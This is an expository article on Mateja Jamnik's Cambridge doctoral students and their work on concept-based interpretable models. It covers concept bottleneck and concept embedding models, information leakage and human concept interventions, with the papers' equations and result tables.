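# Mateja Jamnik's doctoral students and their influence on concept-based interpretability

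## Concept-based models and the students Jamnik supervised

Mateja Jamnik is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. She did her doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1990s under Alan Bundy, on getting computers to prove facts of arithmetic from diagrams. In 2000 she co-founded a conference series on diagrams. In *Research Topics*, Jamnik says she aims to build AI systems that work "in more human-like ways". Since about 2016 her students' work has included explainable AI, which aims to make a model's predictions understandable to the people who use them.

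One branch of explainable AI uses concepts, which are properties that people can name and label, such as "has a red wing". An ordinary image classifier turns pixels into an answer through a very large number of unnamed internal values. A concept-based model ties part of this computation to named concepts, so a person can see which concepts the model detected in an image and, in some designs, correct them.

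### The model the Cambridge group inherited

Most of this work starts from the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues at Stanford and Google described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Given a photograph of a bird, the first part of the network, $g$, turns the pixels $x$ into a score for each concept, such as red wing, black wing or hooked beak. The second part, $f$, predicts the task label, here the species, from those scores alone. The full prediction is therefore $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The paper's bird experiments used Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a standard dataset with 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes.

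If the model scores a red wing as black and names the wrong species, a person can overwrite the wing-colour scores and run $f$ again on the corrected list. This is called a concept intervention. It takes no retraining, and the person can make the correction without knowing the species.

Koh and colleagues simulated the person's corrections using the dataset's own labels. One task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts. Correcting two of those concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The gains on birds were also large, but required correcting several groups of attributes. Without corrections, the CBMs lost little or no accuracy compared with a standard network. The best bird CBM misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, against 17.5% for the standard network, and on the x-rays the CBMs did at least as well.

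How well corrections work depends on the training. One can train $f$ on the true concept values and $g$ separately, or train $g$ first and then $f$ on whatever $g$ predicts, or train both at once on a weighted sum of the two errors:

$$L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x), c_j)$$

Here $L_Y$ is the error on the task label, $L_{C_j}$ is the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. On the x-rays, separate training gave the best results once all ten concepts had been corrected, since $f$ had learned from true values, but slightly worse results with no corrections. When $\lambda$ was too low, joint training produced a model that got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected. Koh and colleagues could not explain why swapping $f$ for a simple linear model left accuracy about the same but made corrections less effective. So a model can predict its concepts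 well and still make poor use of a correction. Espinosa Zarlenga, one of Jamnik's students, later built his doctorate around that problem.

Neither the bottleneck nor the intervention was invented at Cambridge, and the bottleneck predates 2020. Koh and colleagues called it a "classic idea" and cited systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals through named attributes. They added a simple method for converting any network (resizing one layer to one unit per concept, then training those units to match the concept labels) and the first systematic study of interventions.

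### Missing concepts and leaking information

A strict CBM is limited by its list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. In formal terms, a concept set $C$ is complete for a task label $Y$ when

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words: once you know the concepts, the picture $X$ has nothing more to tell you about the label. If it does have more to tell, the concept set is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is the usual case in practice, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need.

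Koh and colleagues had already suggested getting around the problem by letting some information pass directly from the picture to the label predictor. They also saw that if this side channel carries information about wing colour, correcting the wing-colour score may not change the predicted label much.

Information can also get around the bottleneck without a side channel, because a concept score is usually a continuous number, either between 0 and 1 or unbounded, and can carry more information than a yes or no. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) gives an example in which a model classifies digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contain no 4s or 5s. The right answer to both is always no, so the true concepts hold no information about the task. If the continuous scores still predict odd and even better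 than yes-or-no values do, the scores must carry extra information.

This is leakage: information in a concept's representation beyond the concept itself, which the model uses to predict the task label. Espinosa Zarlenga separates two forms. Writing $\hat{C}_i$ for the model's representation of concept $i$ and $C_i$ for the true value, inter-concept leakage means that the representation holds more about some other concept than the true value would,

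$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j),$$

and task leakage means that it holds more about the answer,

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Usage of the term varies slightly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses it for information from outside the concept set. Under that wording, a wing-colour score that also encodes beak shape would not obviously count, since beak shape is in the set.

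Most researchers treat leakage as a defect because overwriting a concept's score may also erase or distort any other information the score carried. Espinosa Zarlenga now defends some leakage, arguing that when the concept set is incomplete, accuracy suffers unless the missing information still reaches the label predictor. Concept embedding models, the Cambridge group's best-known design, are central to this dispute because they give each concept a vector instead of a single number.

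### Who studied with her

The University of Cambridge's *List of PhD students by supervisor* has twenty names under Jamnik. Eight of them have an end date:

| Student | Started | Finished | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matej Urbas | Oct 2009 | Jul 2014 | Mechanising heterogeneous reasoning in theorem provers |
| Botty Dimanov | Oct 2016 | Apr 2021 | Interpretable Deep Learning: Beyond Feature-Importance with Concept-based Explanations |
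| Aaron Stockdill | Oct 2017 | Mar 2022 | Automating representation change across domains for reasoning |
| Dmitry Kazhdan | Oct 2019 | Apr 2024 | Enhancing Interpretability: The role of concept-based explanations across data types |
| Albert Jiang | Oct 2021 | Nov 2024 | Language models for verifiable mathematical automation: Interaction, integration, and autoformalization |
| Andrei Margeloiu | Oct 2020 | Mar 2025 | Tabular Machine Learning on Small-size and High-Dimensional Data |
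| Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga | Oct 2021 | Jan 2026 | HelpWanted: Robust Concept Interventions for Interpretable Deep Neural Networks |
| Konstantin Hemker | Oct 2022 | Oct 2026 | Multimodal Representation Learning for Spatial Biology |

(The end dates run some months behind the theses themselves. Dimanov's carries the date December 2020 and Kazhdan's September 2023.)

A ninth student, Edward Ayers, started in October 2016. The list has "approved" where the others have an end date, and gives the title "Automated explanatory web mathematician", which looks like an old working title. The university's repository holds his finished thesis, *A Tool for Producing Verified, Explainable Proofs*, so he has almost certainly completed and the list is out of date. The thesis presents HumanProof, software that builds computer-checked proofs in the way a human mathematician might. Ayers also worked directly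 with Jamnik, for example on *A Graphical User Interface Framework for Formal Verification* (Ayers, Jamnik and Gowers, 2021).

Only three of the theses in the table centre on concepts. In *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2020), Dimanov first challenged the most popular kind of explanation, which scores each input feature by its importance to a prediction. He altered the parameters of a trained model, used fairness to test the explanations, and found that a feature's apparent importance did not reliably indicate whether the model was fair. He concluded that auditors should not depend on such scores, and proposed concepts as one remedy.

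Kazhdan's *Enhancing Interpretability* (2023) extends the remedy from networks that process images to those that process sequences or graphs. His original topic was finding drug targets, partly funded by the drug company GSK. Espinosa Zarlenga planned to work on concepts from the start. According to Gates Cambridge's *Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga*, he came to the subject after an early job at a machine learning startup and a Cambridge master's degree, with medical diagnosis in mind. His thesis is about interventions, and he is now a junior research fellow at Oxford.

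The other theses belong to different lines of work. Urbas built tools for proofs that mix diagrams with formulas. Stockdill wanted a computer to change how a problem is represented, for example from algebra to a picture, when that would make it easier to solve. Albert Jiang, in *Language models for verifiable mathematical automation*, used language models to help produce mathematics that a machine can check, including by translating it from ordinary prose. Margeloiu worked on tables with few rows and very many columns, which are common in medicine. Hemker started with the quality of machine learning explanations in healthcare but ended up combining several kinds of biological data in one model.

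Two of Jamnik's eleven current students have thesis titles that mention concepts. Haoyan Luo, who started in April 2025, studies concept-based explanations of large language models and interventions on them. Oscar Hill, who started that October, studies richer concept representations for images and for models that combine images with other data. Yael Konforti started in 2024 on concept learning as a way to reduce bias. One University of Cambridge table still lists that topic, but the university's list of students by supervisor now gives her topic as reinforcement learning for program optimisation.

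Several other students work on related topics. Yuval Shalev studies the explainability of language models. Siddarth Mamidanna studies how to control their behaviour through their internal mechanisms instead of through prompts, and Maleakhi Wijaya examines the internal mechanisms of multimodal models to study attacks on them. George Shaikovski works on models that represent a scene as separate objects. Urška Matjašec and Xiangjian Jiang work on tabular data, Julia Komorowska on generating proteins, and Marco Dos Santos on getting machines to propose conjectures. Wenda Li's group page lists Jamnik as Dos Santos's primary supervisor and Albert Jiang, her former student, as another supervisor.

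### Who did not

The Cambridge papers have long and overlapping author lists, so other supervisors' students can easily be mistaken for Jamnik's. Pietro Barbiero is the most likely to be. The list places him under Pietro Liò, another professor in the same department, from October 2020 to October 2023. But his thesis, *Deep concept reasoning*, is very close to the subject of Jamnik's group, and he is a co-author of *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), with Jamnik as the last author. Lucie Charlotte Magister, who has submitted a thesis on concepts in graph neural networks, is also listed under Liò.

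The list names only one supervisor for each student and omits co-supervisors. Komorowska, for instance, appears under Jamnik alone, though Liò co-supervises her. The list therefore does not rule out that Jamnik had some part in supervising Barbiero or Magister, but there is no evidence that she did. There is also no evidence that Barbiero was a postdoc with her. Jamnik's CV gives a total of nine postdocs without naming them, while Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning*, give his post as a fellowship at IBM Research in Switzerland and credit Jamnik as a collaborator.

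Liò also advised Jamnik's students on at least two of the three concept theses, Dimanov's and Kazhdan's. Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher in Cambridge's engineering department, was a third adviser on Dimanov's.

Katie Collins has written with Jamnik on human uncertainty in concept-based systems, but she too was someone else's student. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Katie Collins* profile, she began a doctorate with Weller in October 2022. Collins names Weller as her supervisor and Richard Turner as her adviser. Her publication list has the phrase "equal co-supervision" beside the names of Weller and Jamnik, which may be the source of the confusion, but the phrase refers to one paper on language models and mathematics. Daniel Raggi, who has written with Jamnik on choosing representations, is not listed among her students either.

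The word "adviser" can also mislead. At Cambridge, a student's officially appointed supervisor directs the research, while the academic adviser mostly reads annual reports and offers a second opinion. Jamnik advises but does not supervise a few current students, including Mantas Baksys and Charlotte Out.

The total number of Jamnik's doctoral students is less certain than their names. Her 2024 CV counts 11 who had graduated and 12 whom she was then supervising, but the list, two years later, has only nine who had finished (including Ayers) and 11 current students. No source explains the difference. The list covers only students admitted by the computer science degree committee, and Jamnik also records a doctoral studentship with the Faculty of Education from 2019 to 2023, so the list may well be missing someone, but one missing student would not account for the whole difference.

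### Reading concepts out of a finished network

*Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020), co-authored by Jamnik, Liò and Weller, presented the first of the group's concept methods to address CBMs directly. It came out within months of Koh and colleagues' paper. Koh and colleagues build a network around concepts from the start and need concept labels for all of the training data. CME (concept-based model extraction) instead starts with a network already trained in the normal way and tests whether its behaviour can be described in terms of concepts.

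CME needs a small set of examples with concept labels. For each layer of the network and each concept, it trains a simple predictor to recover the concept from that layer's activity. It then keeps the layer with the lowest error for each concept, since a network may represent simple concepts in early layers and abstract ones in late layers. Together, the chosen predictors form a function $\hat{p}$ from inputs to concepts. Next, CME trains a small readable model $\hat{q}$, either a decision tree or a logistic regression, to predict the original network's labels from those predicted concepts. If $\hat{q}(\hat{p}(x))$ nearly always agrees with the original network, then the concepts are a fair description of what the network does. Kazhdan and colleagues call the rate of agreement fidelity.

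They first tried this on dSprites, a set of simple artificial shapes, where they knew which concepts each network had to use. One network had learned to recognise shape and another to recognise combinations of shape and size. With 100 labelled examples, CME reached a fidelity of 100% on the first and 99.3% on the second. Net2Vec, an earlier method that reads from a single layer and must break "shape" into separate yes-or-no questions, reached 24.5% and 38.3%. As it should, CME failed to recover concepts that the task did not require.

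CME did worse on bird photographs. The original classifier was right 82.7% of the time, and CME's extracted version agreed with it on only 74.4% of photographs, about the same as Net2Vec. Kazhdan and colleagues took this to mean that the classifier was relying on something other than the 112 attributes. That is plausible, since a CBM restricted to those attributes reached only 75.7% accuracy. But agreement would also be low if CME predicted the attributes poorly, and it got at least four of them wrong in a quarter of the test photographs. The bird result alone cannot show whether the classifier ignored a concept or CME failed to find it.

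Kazhdan and colleagues then borrowed the idea of intervention, replacing CME's predictions for the most important attributes with the true values and retraining the final step. With 32 attributes corrected, accuracy passed 96%, about 14 percentage points above the original network. Like Koh and colleagues, they used cleaned labels in which every bird of a species has the same attributes, whatever its photograph shows. These labels nearly identify the species, so the 96% is better evidence that the concept set is nearly complete than that a network could learn to reach that accuracy from the photographs. The corrections changed only the extracted copy, so the original classifier still made the same mistakes.

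## From single numbers to concept embeddings

CME tested whether an ordinary network relied on named concepts. Andrei Margeloiu, another of Jamnik's students, examined a similar question about CBMs, which are trained to use concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, including Jamnik and Weller, ran two main tests, and jointly trained CBMs did badly on both.

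### Scores that predict too much

In one test on the knee x-rays, Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs on a single clinical concept instead of all ten, and compared each with an "oracle" that received the concept's true value. If a CBM's score contained information only about its concept, the CBM should predict the arthritis grade about as well as the oracle. The jointly trained CBMs did far better, with a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, against 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. Their scores therefore contained a good deal of other information about the grade. Separately trained CBMs had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to the oracle's.

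The other test used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a prediction, to measure which parts of a bird photograph each concept score depended on. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. Such mismatches also occurred with separate training.

The saliency result is the weaker evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models. The cleaned bird labels are also a problem because they are identical within a species, so a network that recognises the species from the bird's head can get the leg colour right without using the leg.

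Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that separate training may be the only way to get a CBM that works as intended. But an incomplete concept set reduces accuracy most under separate training. If the label predictor receives only true concept values, it must give two inputs with the same concepts the same label, even when their correct labels differ.

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built a small artificial dataset, Trigonometry, that makes the loss easy to calculate. Each example has three hidden numbers. The concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is whether the first two add up to more than zero. The concepts determine the label when those two numbers have the same sign, but otherwise the label is equally likely to be true or false, so perfect knowledge of the concepts alone allows about 75% accuracy. A CBM with yes-or-no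 concepts reached 77.8%, while one with continuous scores reached 98.4%, so its scores must have encoded the size of the hidden numbers as well as their sign.

### How a concept embedding model works

The concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept more room. An image network first turns the input into a general-purpose vector $\mathbf{h}$. For each concept $i$, two one-layer networks then turn $\mathbf{h}$ into two vectors: $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^+$, for the case where the concept is present, and $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i^-$, for the case where it is absent. A scoring function takes both vectors and outputs a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The concept's embedding is a blend of the two vectors, weighted by that probability. For any one concept, without the index $i$:

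$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{\mathbf{c}}^- + \hat{p}\,\hat{\mathbf{c}}^+$$

The model joins all the embeddings end to end and passes them to the label predictor, a single linear layer. The bird photographs have 112 concepts, so with 16 numbers per embedding, the bottleneck grows from 112 numbers to 1,792.

Suppose that for some photograph $\hat{\mathbf{c}}^+ = (2, 1)$, $\hat{\mathbf{c}}^- = (-1, 0)$ and $\hat{p} = 0.3$. The embedding is

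$$0.7 \times (-1, 0) + 0.3 \times (2, 1) = (-0.1,\ 0.3)$$

A person who sees that the concept is present sets $\hat{p}$ to 1, and the embedding becomes $(2, 1)$. If they say the concept is absent, the embedding becomes $(-1, 0)$. Unlike overwriting a CBM's single score, this correction keeps a vector that the network computed from this photograph, so the embedding can still contain extra information about the photograph.

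The training loss is the same weighted sum of task error and concept error as in a jointly trained CBM, with the concept error computed from the probabilities $\hat{p}_i$. The loss does not penalise a vector for encoding information besides its concept.

With this loss alone, the model responds only weakly to corrections. When $\hat{p}$ is between 0 and 1, the task error adjusts both vectors, so both come to support the right answer and swapping one for the other changes little. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore added RandInt, which makes random interventions during training. Each time the model processes an example, RandInt replaces each $\hat{p}_i$ with the true value with probability 0.25. The wrong vector then has a weight of zero, so the task error adjusts only the right one. The label predictor also trains on unblended vectors, which it will receive after a real correction.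 Raising the probability of intervention slightly lowered accuracy when no corrections were made, and the benefit levelled off at around 0.25.

### The 2022 experiments

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CEMs with four other models: an ordinary network with no concept labels, a CBM with yes-or-no concepts, a CBM with continuous scores, and a Hybrid CBM, which adds unlabelled units to the bottleneck until it is as large as the CEM's. All the CBMs were trained jointly. They tested the models on three artificial datasets and two sets of photographs. One set shows birds and has a nearly complete set of concepts. The other, CelebA, shows celebrity faces. Eight yes-or-no attributes define its 256 classes, but the models get concept labels for only six of these attributes.

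Task accuracy, in per cent:

| Dataset | No concepts | Yes-or-no CBM | Continuous CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Birds (CUB) | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

On photographs, the CEM beat the ordinary network by about four percentage points. Its lead over the Hybrid CBM is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap on both datasets. All the concept models predicted the concepts about equally well.

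The CEM also needed few concept labels. With 28 of the 112 bird concepts, it still identified 76.8% of the birds and got 95.5% of the concept values right. The Hybrid CBM did about as well (77.2% and 95.3%), while the CBMs without extra units lost more accuracy as the number of concepts fell.

When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected the models' concepts, the CEM's predictions improved, but the Hybrid CBM's barely changed. On the faces, the CEM gained more than any CBM. On the birds, where the concepts are nearly complete, CBMs with continuous scores, except those trained sequentially, tended to gain more from correct interventions than the CEM. So the abstract's claim that interventions work better in CEMs than in standard CBMs holds only for the faces, where the concepts are incomplete. The CEM did cope better with a few wrong corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggested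 that this is because even the wrong vector holds useful information about the task.

### Is it beyond the trade-off?

The accuracy claim in the paper's subtitle, "Beyond the Accuracy-Explainability Trade-Off", is well supported. To measure explainability, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues devised a concept alignment score. They group test images that have similar vectors for a concept, then check whether the images in each group have the same true value for that concept. On birds, CEMs scored 86.1 out of 100 and the continuous CBM scored 80.8. On faces, CEMs scored 79.5 and the continuous CBM scored 75.6.

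This score measures whether the vector contains the concept, but doesn't penalize any other information in it. On birds, the network trained without concept labels scored 82.1, higher than both CBMs without extra units. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues put this down to attributes that occur in only a few species, because a network that groups birds by species also groups them by those attributes. That explanation is reasonable, but it means a high score on this dataset is weak evidence of explainability.

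Results on two of the artificial datasets show that CEM vectors contain information beyond their own concepts. In Dot, the concepts give which side of a fixed line each of two arrows lies on, and the label is whether the arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. The true concepts alone allow at most 75% accuracy. The CEM reached 97.1%, so its vectors must have held finer information about the angles. In XOR, the label is whether exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear layer can only add up a contribution from each vector. If each vector depended only on its own concept, no such sum could give the right answer in all four cases. The CEM was right 99.2% of the time, so at least one vector must have contained information about the other concept.

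(The same reasoning makes the comparison with CBMs less impressive. The XOR concepts are complete, and the CBMs failed because the linear layer could not combine them. A slightly more flexible label predictor would have fixed that without any vectors.)

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the 84 unused bird concepts from a bottleneck trained on the other 28. The classifiers were right 94.3% of the time with the CEM's vectors and 91.8% with the Hybrid CBM's. The researchers count this as a sign of interpretability, but a critic could call it inter-concept leakage. Classifiers given the true concept values could also predict the unused concepts to some extent, because the attributes of a species occur together.

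The results therefore support a narrower claim than the subtitle's, that a CEM can predict named concepts and respond to corrections without losing accuracy. They do not show that a CEM's answers depend only on those concepts, and in the artificial tasks the answers clearly depended on other information too.

### Rules that a person can read

Critics also object that the individual numbers in an embedding have no meaning. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna et al., 2023) makes this objection, and Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik had all worked on the CEM before co-writing it. If the vector for "yellow" begins (2.3, 0.3, −3.5), nobody can say what the 2.3 stands for. A linear layer on top of such vectors is simple, but a person can't interpret its weights.

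Their alternative, the Deep Concept Reasoner, builds a logical rule from the embeddings and then applies it to the concepts' truth values. For each class, one small network determines from a concept's embedding whether the concept is relevant, and another determines whether the rule should require it to be present or absent. For the class "banana", with the concepts soft, round and yellow, the networks might mark soft as irrelevant and produce the rule "yellow and not round".

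Truth values range from 0 to 1, and in the experiments an "and" statement takes the lowest value among its parts. If an object is 0.2 round and 0.9 yellow, "not round" has the value 0.8 and "yellow" has 0.9, so the model gives "banana" a value of 0.8.

Barbiero and colleagues compared this model with decision trees and other readable models that used only truth values. Its area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of classification, was higher by up to about 25 percentage points. It also recovered the correct rules for XOR. In adding two handwritten digits, it learned its own rules and reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the best system given the rules in advance.

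This addresses the complaint about unreadable dimensions, at least for the last step. A person can read the rule, check the truth values and see why the answer followed. It does not prevent leakage, because the networks that generate the rule still take the full embeddings as input and can generate a different rule for every image, so two images with identical concept values can get different answers. The model's advantage was largest on Dot and CelebA, where the concepts leave out information that the label depends on. A fixed rule over truth values could not supply that information, so it must have come from the choice of rule. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the model's overall behaviour may not be directly interpretable, even though each rule is.

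### Measuring what the vectors carry

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, made the most detailed measurements of leakage in CEMs. They trained CEMs with 16-number embeddings on three artificial datasets, the birds, and a set of skin lesion images, while varying the weight on concept error and the rate of random interventions. Their main measure is how much of the uncertainty about the label a single concept's vector removes, averaged over the $k$ concepts:

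$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{I(\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i;\, Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. For ordinary CBMs, Parisini and colleagues subtract the same quantity for the true concepts, which leaves only the excess. They could not do that for CEMs, because estimates of mutual information are biased by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. The CEM figures are therefore useful for ranking CEMs against each other, but they do not measure the absolute amount of leakage.

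CEMs whose vectors held more information about the label had higher task accuracy, while concept accuracy was unrelated to task accuracy. Parisini and colleagues also point to an earlier result from the CEM paper, where removing up to 90% of the bird concepts hardly changed the model's accuracy. They took this as evidence that CEMs owe their success to leakage. That is compatible with the original interpretation by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who had presented the result as showing that CEMs need fewer concept labels.

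In ordinary CBMs, putting more weight on the concepts reduces leakage, at least up to a point. In CEMs, it made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others. Where concepts are correlated in the data, part of that increase may not be leakage, because the measure does not subtract the information that the true concept values carry about each other.

Parisini and colleagues also identified alignment leakage, which could arise from RandInt. A correction always selects the vector that matches the truth, so training can put more information about the label into that vector than into the other one. The correction then improves the answer partly by giving the label predictor more information about the label, whatever the concept means. They found this on the birds dataset and one artificial dataset, but not on the other three. This implies that a CEM can respond very well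 to corrections and still leak heavily, so good intervention results cannot settle the argument. Parisini and colleagues concluded that CEMs favour accuracy over interpretability and may be a poor choice for high-risk uses.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) looked for one missing concept. They generated pictures of robots and sorted them into two types using a known rule about body parts. One version of the concept list left out whether the feet were pointed or flat and named six foot shapes instead. In the test set, 40% of the robots had foot shapes that never appeared in training.

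A simple classifier trained on the CEM's vectors for those unfamiliar robots recovered "pointed or flat" with 99% accuracy, so the missing concept had leaked into the vectors. But a classifier trained on the familiar robots was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The leaked information was in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar robots could not use.

| Concept list | Model | Accuracy with no corrections | Accuracy with all uncertain concepts corrected |
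|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Complete | CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| Foot shape missing | CBM | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Foot shape missing | CEM | 85.8% | 87.6% |

An ordinary network reached 88%. With the incomplete list, the CEM outperformed the plain CBM but not the ordinary network. With the complete list, the plain CBM gained more from corrections than the CEM did, as it had on the bird dataset in 2022.

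### Whether leakage does harm

In his defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics rarely define interpretability in a measurable way. He also argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This second argument looks wrong for a strict CBM. Missing concepts make it less accurate, but a person can still trace every prediction to the concept values.

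His argument is stronger on corrections, which can at least be measured. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when people correct it, and proposes two conditions for this. The representation should keep all the information about the label that the concepts lack (sufficiency), and the information about each known concept should stay in the part that a correction changes (localisation).

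A few months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that these conditions are not enough. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, replacing a wrong concept with the right one can increase the error by any amount. Roughly, the extra information may have adapted to the model's mistakes. If someone then corrects a concept but leaves the extra information unchanged, the two no longer match.

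The proof concerns Hybrid CBMs, where the extra information stays fixed when a person corrects a concept. It does not directly apply to CEMs, because correcting a concept in a CEM replaces its whole vector, but a corrected vector might still fit badly with uncorrected ones. In experiments, Verghese and colleagues found more harm when the concept set was incomplete. Training the model to do well once every concept is correct reduced the harm when all concepts were corrected, but did not reliably prevent it when a person corrected only some of them.

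## Training models to use human corrections

Corrections can fail to help because of leakage, but a more basic reason is that most concept models are trained without them. In ordinary joint training, the label predictor receives only the network's own concept scores, so it adapts to their typical errors. When a person corrects two scores out of ten, the label predictor receives a mix of true and predicted values unlike anything in its training. The training loss also doesn't reward it for improving as more of the values become true.

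RandInt, which makes random corrections while a CEM trains, partly fixes this. But in *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) argue that it penalises a wrong answer equally however many corrections came before, so training does not specifically reward the model for improving with more help. They also argue that it treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected, whereas a busy expert would want to start with the ones that matter most. Their intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM) keeps the CEM's architecture but changes its training.

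### Rehearsing corrections

For each training example, IntCEM simulates a short session with a helper:

1. It corrects a random starting set of concepts, including each with probability 0.25.
2. It draws a number $T$ of further corrections. The maximum rises from 2 to 6 as training goes on.
3. A small extra network, the policy, takes the current concept vectors and a record of what the helper has already corrected, and outputs a probability for each concept. The procedure samples one concept, fills in its true value from the dataset, and repeats this until it has made $T$ corrections.
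4. It compares the predicted labels from before and after those $T$ corrections with the right answer.

The loss on the task label is then

$$\frac{\text{CE}(y, \hat{y}_0) + \gamma^T\,\text{CE}(y, \hat{y}_T)}{1+\gamma^T}$$

where CE is cross-entropy (a standard measure of prediction error), $\hat{y}_0$ is the prediction before the $T$ corrections and $\hat{y}_T$ the prediction after them. With $\gamma = 1.1$, the usual setting, an error after six corrections counts about 1.8 times as much as an error before them.

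The full loss also includes the usual concept error and a term that trains the policy to imitate another policy called Skyline. Skyline tries every possible next correction and picks the one that most raises the probability of the correct label. It needs that label to make the choice, so it can be used during training but not in practice.

Other researchers had already proposed rules for choosing which concept to ask about. Koh and colleagues used a fixed order, starting with the concepts that the model predicted worst. Chauhan and colleagues (2022), who also proposed Skyline, introduced CooP, which combines the model's uncertainty about a concept with how much the concept's true value is expected to change the predicted label. Shin and colleagues (2023) describe a simpler rule, which is to ask about the concept whose probability is closest to 50%. These rules all apply to a model that has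 already been trained, while IntCEM learns its policy along with the rest of the model.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared IntCEM with a CEM of the same architecture and four kinds of CBM. They used the birds with all 112 concepts, the birds with only 22, the celebrity faces, and two tasks that involve adding twelve handwritten digits. The corrections came from the datasets' labels, and except in the last column, the concepts to correct were chosen at random. Task accuracy, in per cent:

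| Task | Share of concept groups corrected | Joint CBM | CEM | IntCEM | IntCEM with its learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | None | 75.0 | 79.0 | 78.0 | – |
| | 25% | 83.2 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 94.1 |
| | 50% | 92.3 | 89.7 | 96.1 | 99.2 |
| | All | 96.4 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Birds, 22 concepts | None | 59.7 | 75.5 | 74.7 | – |
| | 25% | 60.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| | 50% | 66.1 | 82.3 | 85.9 | 90.7 |
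| | All | 76.7 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Faces, 6 concepts | None | 24.2 | 31.0 | 38.1 | – |
| | 25% | 25.2 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| | 50% | 27.2 | 38.8 | 52.0 | 62.0 |
| | All | 29.4 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

IntCEM loses at most about a percentage point of accuracy without corrections and gains a good deal with them. It also fixes a problem seen in 2022, when some plain CBMs gained more than the CEM from corrections on the bird dataset.

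### Which part of the method does the work

Training on corrected concepts seems to matter, but the heavier penalty for errors after help seems to make little difference. On the bird data, results hardly changed as $\gamma$ went from 0.5 to 2, even though values below 1 make an error after help count for less than one before it.

The policy's effect during training varied by task. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced it with random choices, accuracy with a quarter of the concept groups corrected stayed at 88.5% on the birds but fell from 42.3% to 33.5% on the faces. Accuracy on the digit tasks barely changed.

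The learned policy is decent at choosing what to ask a person, but not clearly better than the older rules. The paper describes it as at least as good as CooP. That's roughly true on the birds (94.1% for the policy and 94.7% for CooP after a quarter of the corrections) and true on the digits, but on the faces the policy reached 47.6% and CooP 50.7%. The policy takes 2.9 milliseconds per query on the birds, compared with 4.8 for CooP. But Shin and colleagues' simple rule is just as fast, and on the same IntCEMs it reached 93.4% on the birds and 50.8% on the faces.

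Leakage probably explains much of the gain on the faces. A CBM with all six concepts corrected got only 29.4%, so IntCEM, which reached 70.0%, must have used information about the two attributes missing from the concept set. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured how much each concept's representation reveals about other concepts, and IntCEM's revealed more than the CEM's on four of the five tasks. They suggested that leakage might be a healthy by-product of richer representations, which is close to the position Espinosa Zarlenga defended at length in 2026.

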